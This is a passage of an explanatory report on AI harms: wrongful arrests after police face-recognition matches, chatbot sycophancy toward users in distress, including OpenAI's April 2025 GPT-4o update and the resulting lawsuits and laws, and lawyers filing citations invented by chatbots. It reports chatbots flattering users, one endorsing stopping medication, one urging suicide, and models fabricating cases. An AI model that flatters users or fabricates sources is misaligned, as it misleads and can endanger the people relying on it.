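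Officers arrested him on his front lawn on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show them it was somebody else. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later. The *New York Times* reported his arrest that June. It was the first wrongful arrest of this kind to become public.

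Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed poor investigation. He also guessed that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people about 96% of the time, which he meant as an argument for human investigators. Officers had nonetheless treated its output as grounds to put a man in a lineup.

Williams sued in 2021, and in June 2024 Detroit settled, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt rules for police use of face recognition. Officers may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match, or on a match followed by a photo lineup. They need independent evidence against a person before they hold the lineup. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the arrest had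 violated Williams's rights.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake ID defrauded several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photo on the ID through their own face recognition software. The search returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that West Fargo passed this result on to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed the search had also included the surveillance photos.

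The match may not have been false in the strict sense. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later pointed out that a fake ID doesn't have to show the person who carries it. If the card had a picture of Lipps, the software identified her correctly, but the detectives accused her of a crime committed by the person who carried it. Fargo's detectives asked for a warrant based on the match, while West Fargo's detectives, who had the same match, charged nobody because they thought they did not have enough evidence.

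A prosecutor and a judge approved it, and officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps on July 14. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), she reached the jail in Fargo's county on October 30 and left on December 24, after 108 days locked up in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota. Fargo's police were not responsible for all of that time. Lipps's own complaint attributes part of the wait to alleged probation violations in an unrelated Tennessee matter, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). FindLaw attributes it to her fight against extradition.

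Fargo's police say they did not know she was in the local jail until December 5. A week later, her lawyer told them about bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges 11 days after that, on December 23, but without prejudice, which means they could bring them again.

Zibolski at first defended the investigation. WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* quotes him as saying that improper arrests do sometimes happen and that nobody yet knew what part, if any, Lipps had played. A week later, on March 24, 2026, he admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the case was still open. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) says he told reporters that detectives had overlooked steps, that he had found no malice, and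 that there might be no discipline. WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* adds that he and his senior staff had not known West Fargo owned face recognition software. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that other people came to detectives' attention when they finally submitted the surveillance photos to the state's system.

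Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck in September 2026 for $10 million. She alleges that Heck asked for the warrant without a proper investigation, that she differs from the woman on video in build, features and tattoos, and that the department did not train or supervise its officers in using face recognition. She also says that she lost her home and car while in jail. One of her lawyers told Ratanpal (2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*) that the city had never formally cleared her name. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

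### Why "only a lead" is a weak safeguard

The FBI told NPR in 2016 that it used face recognition only for leads and never for positive identification. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify what counts as confirmation. Police often ask an eyewitness to confirm the match, but the face search itself makes the eyewitness's identification unreliable.

Suppose a candidate has a 1-in-11 chance of being the culprit, as in the example above, and a witness picks a real culprit out of a lineup 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other people in the lineup, she might pick him 5% of the time. Her choice would then raise the chance that police have the right person from 9% to about 62%. But software selects people because they look like the culprit. If she would pick such a lookalike 60% of the time, her choice raises the chance only to about 12%,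 though she sounds just as confident to the detective.

Detroit police repeated this mistake after the Williams case. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search and a photo lineup. Craig's successor, James White, blamed poor police work rather than the software (Michigan Public, *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame*, 2023). Although White was right that software does not arrest anyone, face recognition is unsafe in a department where detectives don't check its matches thoroughly.

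Officers may also trust a match more than the evidence against it. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the arrest of Richard Dillon in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told police that he had been more than 300 miles away, which should have led them to test the match. Instead, they used it to discredit his alibi. A detective whose last few matches were right may see little reason to keep checking. Further reviewers do not help much if they rely on the same detective. In the Lipps case, the prosecutor and the judge worked from what the police had submitted.

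Defence lawyers might catch the error, but only if somebody tells them about the search. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, ran about 8,000 searches a month in 2016, and the county's public defender told Garvie and colleagues that the sheriff's office had never disclosed one as evidence that might help a defendant. The ACLU of Minnesota (2023) filed a lawsuit for Kylese Perryman, who also says police wrongly arrested him. His lawyers wrote in the lawsuit that they could not find out who ran face searches for the county in his case.

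### What audits and reporters found

Police have often ignored their own rules. In 2016, only nine of the 52 agencies that Garvie and colleagues examined indicated that they logged and audited searches for misuse, and only the Michigan State Police could show that its audits worked. The Pinellas sheriff answered "No, not really" when asked whether his office checked for misuse.

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that federal law enforcement staff had run about 60,000 face recognition searches while their agencies required no training in the technology. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that local police seldom told defendants about the software and sometimes wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". In January 2025 it reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people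 after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy.

The newspaper could examine only departments that kept detailed records and released them, so its findings do not give a national rate of violations. Departments that keep no records may well be worse. Still, a few careless detectives cannot account for violations at 15 departments.

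### The defence of face recognition

Police have good reasons for wanting this technology. In 2018 officers in Maryland used it to identify a man who had just killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper and would not give his name. New York's police made 9,850 search requests in 2019 and got 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. A possible match does not necessarily solve a case, but some of these investigations might have stalled without one.

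Defenders also point out that few errors are known. CBS News counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology. Clearview AI, a company that searches photos collected from the web, said in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. That would be roughly one known wrongful arrest, involving any vendor's software, for every 80,000 Clearview searches. Police also made wrongful arrests long before they had this software, often because an eyewitness was mistaken. If face searches replace weaker evidence, they could reduce the number of wrongful arrests.

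That last argument is good, and better records could test it. The argument from the ratio is much weaker, because most searches do not lead to an arrest and most false arrests probably never reach the news. For a case to become public, the person has to prove their innocence, learn that police used face recognition, and then sue or talk to a reporter. Suppose that half complete the first step, a fifth of those the second, and a fifth of those the third. The public would hear of 2% of cases, so a dozen known cases would mean about 600 in all. If 80% succeeded at each step, the total would be about 23. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures. People who plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never appear in any count.

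A police department's clean record with face recognition can prove little, as New York shows. The city's police used to say they knew of no false arrest there based on a face recognition match. In April 2025, they arrested Trevis Williams in an indecent exposure case after a face recognition search and a lineup. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and his phone had been miles away at the time.

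### Rules that bind the police

San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in mid-2019, less than three years after Georgetown Law's report *The Perpetual Line-Up*. That was a short delay, but the ban covered only one city. According to the school's web page on what followed the report, a Maryland legislator responded with a bill, but Maryland's law took effect only in October 2024. It bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest, and requires prosecutors to disclose the search to the defence.

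Legislators could have written such a law in 2017 without new research. But police departments had a useful tool, and its mistakes mostly harmed people with little political influence. Lawsuits can win damages for some of that harm, but the people who made the decision don't always pay them. When Lipps's lawyers appeared, Fargo contacted its insurance carrier. Police departments also hold most of the evidence about errors, so a legislator who wants proof that the problem is widespread has to ask departments that would rather not have the law.

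Fargo tightened its rules within days of admitting its mistakes. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) describes a temporary directive that required commanders to approve searches and banned using other departments' systems. A permanent policy followed on March 25, 2026. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest or probable cause. Detectives should submit every image they have of an incident, record each search in their reports, and review the independent evidence with a supervisor before sending a case to a prosecutor.

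Those steps would probably have kept Lipps out of jail. But the policy does not expressly require anyone to tell a defendant about a search, and it is weaker than a law because a later chief can rewrite it. Zibolski retired two days after the policy took effect.

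## Chatbots that flatter users and fail people in distress

Someone who confides in a chatbot usually has nobody checking its replies. If the chatbot agrees with whatever they write, it can reinforce a delusion or a belief that nobody would miss them. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

### Warnings from ELIZA to GPT-3

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He was alarmed that such a simple program could create such strong illusions so quickly, and that some psychiatrists thought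 computers could treat patients.

Weizenbaum warned about attachment. A warning about dangerous advice came in October 2020, when the French health technology company Nabla published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one test, an invented patient asked whether to commit suicide, and the model answered that they should.

Two years later, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) became the first paper to measure sycophancy on a large scale. It tested models with short biographies of imaginary users, followed by questions about politics, philosophy and AI research. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would favour. The largest agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on philosophy and AI research, and training on human preferences did not remove the tendency.

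Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, the chatbots often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In August 2023, a team at Google had shown that some extra training on simple artificial examples reduced sycophancy, so developers already had a partial remedy.

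The first death that the press linked to a modern chatbot came soon after the first measurements. In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot named Eliza on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. He had already been severely anxious about climate change, and no court has examined what caused his death.

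### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. Next, they use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Much of the scoring depends on human approval. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would choose.

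People tend to choose answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons between answers and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters may choose such answers without wanting flattery, because they often cannot check the facts, and a well-written answer that confirms what they already think can seem more accurate than a correction.

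Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good frank one 60% of the time. The usual model of these comparisons gives each answer a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

A 60% preference therefore means that the flattering answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher. Developers usually train the model to maximise its score minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of flattery by e^(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, that is

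1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

A model that originally flattered users in 10% of such answers would do so in about 86%. In practice, training stops before it reaches this optimum, and developers include other scores that penalize flattery. How sycophantic the model becomes then depends on how much weight each score gets.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI got that balance wrong in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The model had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year, and the company had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the release happened.

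The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

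The company did not publish the weights, but a small change can be enough. Suppose that the main signal gives flattery a score of −1 and the thumbs signal gives it +2. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, flattery scores

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4,

so training discourages it. At 40%, the total is +0.2 and training encourages it.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered ways a malicious user could do harm, but also included questions about suicide and health. None of the tests that could hold up a launch measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

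Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. But they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. But this kind of test relies on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product, all of which can rise when a chatbot flatters its users. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' approval, so it was evaluating the model with the same kind of feedback it had used to train it.

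The company therefore had good numbers but also vague unease from a few testers. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch similarly had a real concern but not the kind of evidence their managers expected.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples, including one in which ChatGPT praised a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

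OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later the fuller account promised several changes. The company would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to expert testers
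- let some volunteers try certain updates early
- announce even minor updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

These were sensible pledges, but nobody outside the company could enforce them.

In Bazerman's terms, OpenAI recognised the threat but did not prioritise it. Competition might make a company reluctant to delay a launch, as the competition table suggests, but OpenAI does not mention rivals in its account, and there is no direct evidence that they affected this decision. A simpler explanation is that the company measured how much users liked the model but not how much it flattered them. OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it said had become much more common within a year.

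### Users prefer the flattering version

A company that reduces flattery may displease its customers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models still took their side 51% of the time.

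The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, which is why thumbs ratings are a poor safeguard. The experiments measured people's intentions after brief conversations about ordinary disputes, so they cannot show what months of flattery do to someone who is suicidal or delusional.

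OpenAI encountered this preference in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many users complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Newer models flatter users less on the developers' own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5%. In December 2025, Anthropic reported large improvements in its own models, but it also ran a harder test in which they had to continue real conversations where earlier models had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of cases and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Both models are now out of date, but the test matters because people in distress often have long conversations, and a model that responds well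 at first may later accept a delusion and keep going along with it.

### A million users a week with signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI published the first large estimate of how many users in distress its chatbot meets. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the number of weekly users at the time as about 800 million. That makes

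800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

The estimate is uncertain because such conversations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag 800 real cases and about 700 false ones. The estimated rate would be 0.15% instead of the true 0.10%, even though the detector missed 200 people. OpenAI warns that its system produces false positives and that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

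Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to it for help, and the estimate has no comparison group of similar people who did not use a chatbot. Suicidal planning is also common without chatbots. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each was planning suicide during one week of that year, the share of adults doing so in any given week would be about 0.03%, and if each was doing so during six weeks, it would be about 0.16%, close to OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT has users of all ages around the world and many of those planning suicide would never mention it to ChatGPT.

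The number of people who get a harmful answer would be more useful, but OpenAI did not publish it. If 1% of the 1.2 million did, that would be 12,000 people a week. The company did publish results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations for each of three problems. In the table, a "good" answer is one that met OpenAI's own standards.

| Problem | Share of weekly users with signs of it | Good answers, GPT-5 in August 2025 | Good answers, GPT-5 in October 2025 | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
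|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The company also wrote the standards and built the automated grader. The clinicians, who compared answers independently, found smaller improvements and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

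Still, three months after promising to take sycophancy more seriously, OpenAI launched a default model that scored only 27% on the company's later test for conversations with people who might be delusional. OpenAI then fixed most of those failures in about two months, which suggests the main obstacle had not been technical.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Many people in distress cannot afford a therapist, face a long wait for one or are too ashamed to talk to anybody. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide might leave them without help. The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published the trial in the medical journal *NEJM AI* in 2025.

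The trial enrolled 210 adults with depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Half got Therabot for four weeks and half went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, much more than among people on the waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make any treatment look better. The team had trained Therabot on conversations written by experts, staff monitored its messages, and the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal. The trial showed that a carefully supervised chatbot can relieve common symptoms, but it did not show that ChatGPT is safe in a crisis.

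Evidence about suicidal users is weaker. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them said, unprompted, that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Some of them may well be alive because of it. However, the survey reached only people still using the app, so it could not include anyone who had died.

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025. Those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use rather than the reverse.

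On this evidence, chatbots probably help many people with mild or moderate symptoms, and nobody knows whether they prevent more suicides than they contribute to. A ban would therefore be hard to justify, but the benefits do not depend on flattery. Therabot's developers did not need to make it agree with users' delusions for it to treat depression.

### The lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that Garcia blamed his death on his long, intimate conversations with the app's characters and also sued Google and the company's two founders.

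In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to continue. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. The judge was not prepared to treat them as protected speech at that stage, and she let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. She did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and no jury will, because Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.

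The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, brought the first such case against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT became Adam's confidant, and that OpenAI already had technology to stop users from obtaining copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm.

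On the day they sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In court that November, the company denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous answer in between.

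Adam died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so that update cannot have contributed. Other plaintiffs blame GPT-4o more generally. Fortune (2025) reports on seven cases filed in California that November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released the model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

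In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed on two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of claiming without good reason that ChatGPT was safe. They also say ChatGPT makes users dependent through sycophancy and by imitating human emotion. Florida had filed a similar case in June.

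Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple blame Google's Gemini chatbot for encouraging their 13-year-old daughter to plan her suicide. She used the chatbot on a school laptop.

The rulings so far have been about procedure. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a case over a man who killed his mother and then himself overlapped too much with one in state court. OpenAI has also disputed that it had any duty to intervene. In a case over a mass shooting in Florida, it argued that it could not have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

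None of the cases over a user's suicide appears to have reached trial by the start of December 2026. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. California law generally requires a defect in ChatGPT to have been a substantial factor in the harm, not its only cause, so a jury could find OpenAI liable even if a user had been suicidal before.

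Lawsuits may have contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but does not specify how much the lawsuits contributed. Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023, but by 2026 it was worth so little that damages were a weak deterrent. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder for the app offered a little over $32 million, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and other assets.

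The app will continue under its new owner. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale because the company's records include private conversations from 2.1 million American accounts belonging to minors.

### Companion chatbot laws and age checks

Italy's data protection authority took the first binding measure in February 2023, before the Belgian death became public. It ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people. American states first took binding measures more than two years later.

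| In force | Measure | Main effect | Time since Nabla's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italian order against Replika | Bars the company from using Italians' data | 2 years 3 months |
| May 2025 | Utah's law on mental health chatbots | Requires disclosure, and limits advertising and the sale of users' data | 4 years 6 months |
| August 2025 | Illinois's law on AI therapy | Bans AI from providing therapy | 4 years 9 months |
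| November 2025 | New York's companion law | Requires a plan for detecting and responding to suicidal users | 5 years |
| January 2026 | California's companion chatbot law | Adds protections for minors and a right to sue | 5 years 2 months |

The delay was thus a little over two years until the first action anywhere, and four and a half years in the United States. Counting from Weizenbaum's warning would add decades, but for most of that time very few people had a chatbot to confide in.

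California's law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts some products, such as customer service bots. Operators must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide, must refer suicidal users to crisis services, and must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content and must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

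Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed this law. The bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom argued that it might in effect ban minors from using companion chatbots. His concern was fair, since no developer could honestly promise that a chatbot would never fail, but the law he signed gives less protection to a teenager who has lied about their age.

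Companies have started to check ages themselves. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it began to estimate from people's behaviour whether they were minors. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie. Age checks don't protect adults, who brought or inspired most of the seven cases from November 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which apply its safety rules more consistently.

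SB 243 covers what a chatbot does in a crisis but does not restrict the flattery that may come before one. Its reminders may not help much, because Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program. A rule against sycophancy would be hard to write, since regulators would have to define how much agreement is too much. They could more easily require developers to test for it before each launch and publish the results, as OpenAI might have done in April 2025. California will get some data from July 2027, when operators must start reporting to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

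## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers, unlike people in crisis, can reasonably be expected to check a chatbot's answers. They have the training and a professional duty to check, and a judge can punish those who don't. Looking up a cited case takes minutes. If people neglected AI risks only because the harm falls on somebody else, lawyers should have quickly stopped citing invented cases.

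They did not need a new law either. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments have a basis in existing law. OpenAI warned when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and lawyers were filing invented cases by March 2023. Rule 11 long predates that warning, so there was no delay between the warning and a binding measure. The harm counts as unaddressed because the rule did not prevent it.

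### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. On March 1, 2023, his lawyers filed a response that cited and quoted at least six decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, records the lawyers' explanation that their firm's research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

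Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find the decisions. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies. They filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

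Newspapers around the world covered the case. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, hoped the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that hope naive.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. It had 206 cases that July (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). "Hallucination" is the usual term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

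Most entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Better detection probably accounts for part of that rise. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools, and before 2025 nobody could refer a case to him. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for. Suppose 5,000 filings a year contain invented citations. If the share that courts notice and write about rises from 1% to 10%, the number of cases added to the database each year rises from 50 to 500, even though lawyers are no more careless than before.

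Detection can also get worse. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an alert that a librarian set up on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, to find these decisions. The alert stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording of its notices about them.

New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by November 23, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though late additions may raise that figure. Charlotin told Robert that the main reason for the decline was better AI models and tools, and that he did not consider hallucinations a major problem overall. Judges may also have stopped writing about fake citations as such citations became routine.

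### Why language models invent sources

A language model learns the form of a citation more easily than the facts in it. In "995 F.2d 348", the numbers give the volume and page of a series of law reports. Millions of documents use this format, but no pattern connects a case's name to its page. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give an example in which a model attached that citation to a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The page belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

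In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed that writing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. Roughly, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice the rate at which it would missort an even mixture of the two. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Page numbers of obscure cases are similar, because few documents mention them.

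The result does not make errors inevitable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make none. Developers could teach a model to give that answer in later training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer cost three points, a model with probability *p* of being right would gain from guessing only if

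*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.75.

Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the leading tests to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Their argument explains why models guess, but we can't use it to predict how often a finished product will guess, because developers can train a model to be cautious or connect it to a database of real cases.

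In *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), models read 5,314 passages from court opinions and chose which ruling each passage cited. For 1,670 passages, the right ruling was not among the options, so the correct answer was "none". Six ordinary language models chose a ruling anyway in 38% to 86% of those cases. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the best models may do better. A different type of model, which returns probabilities instead of text, did so in 30% of those cases, but it also answered "none" for 26% of the passages where the right ruling was available.

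### Measured error rates

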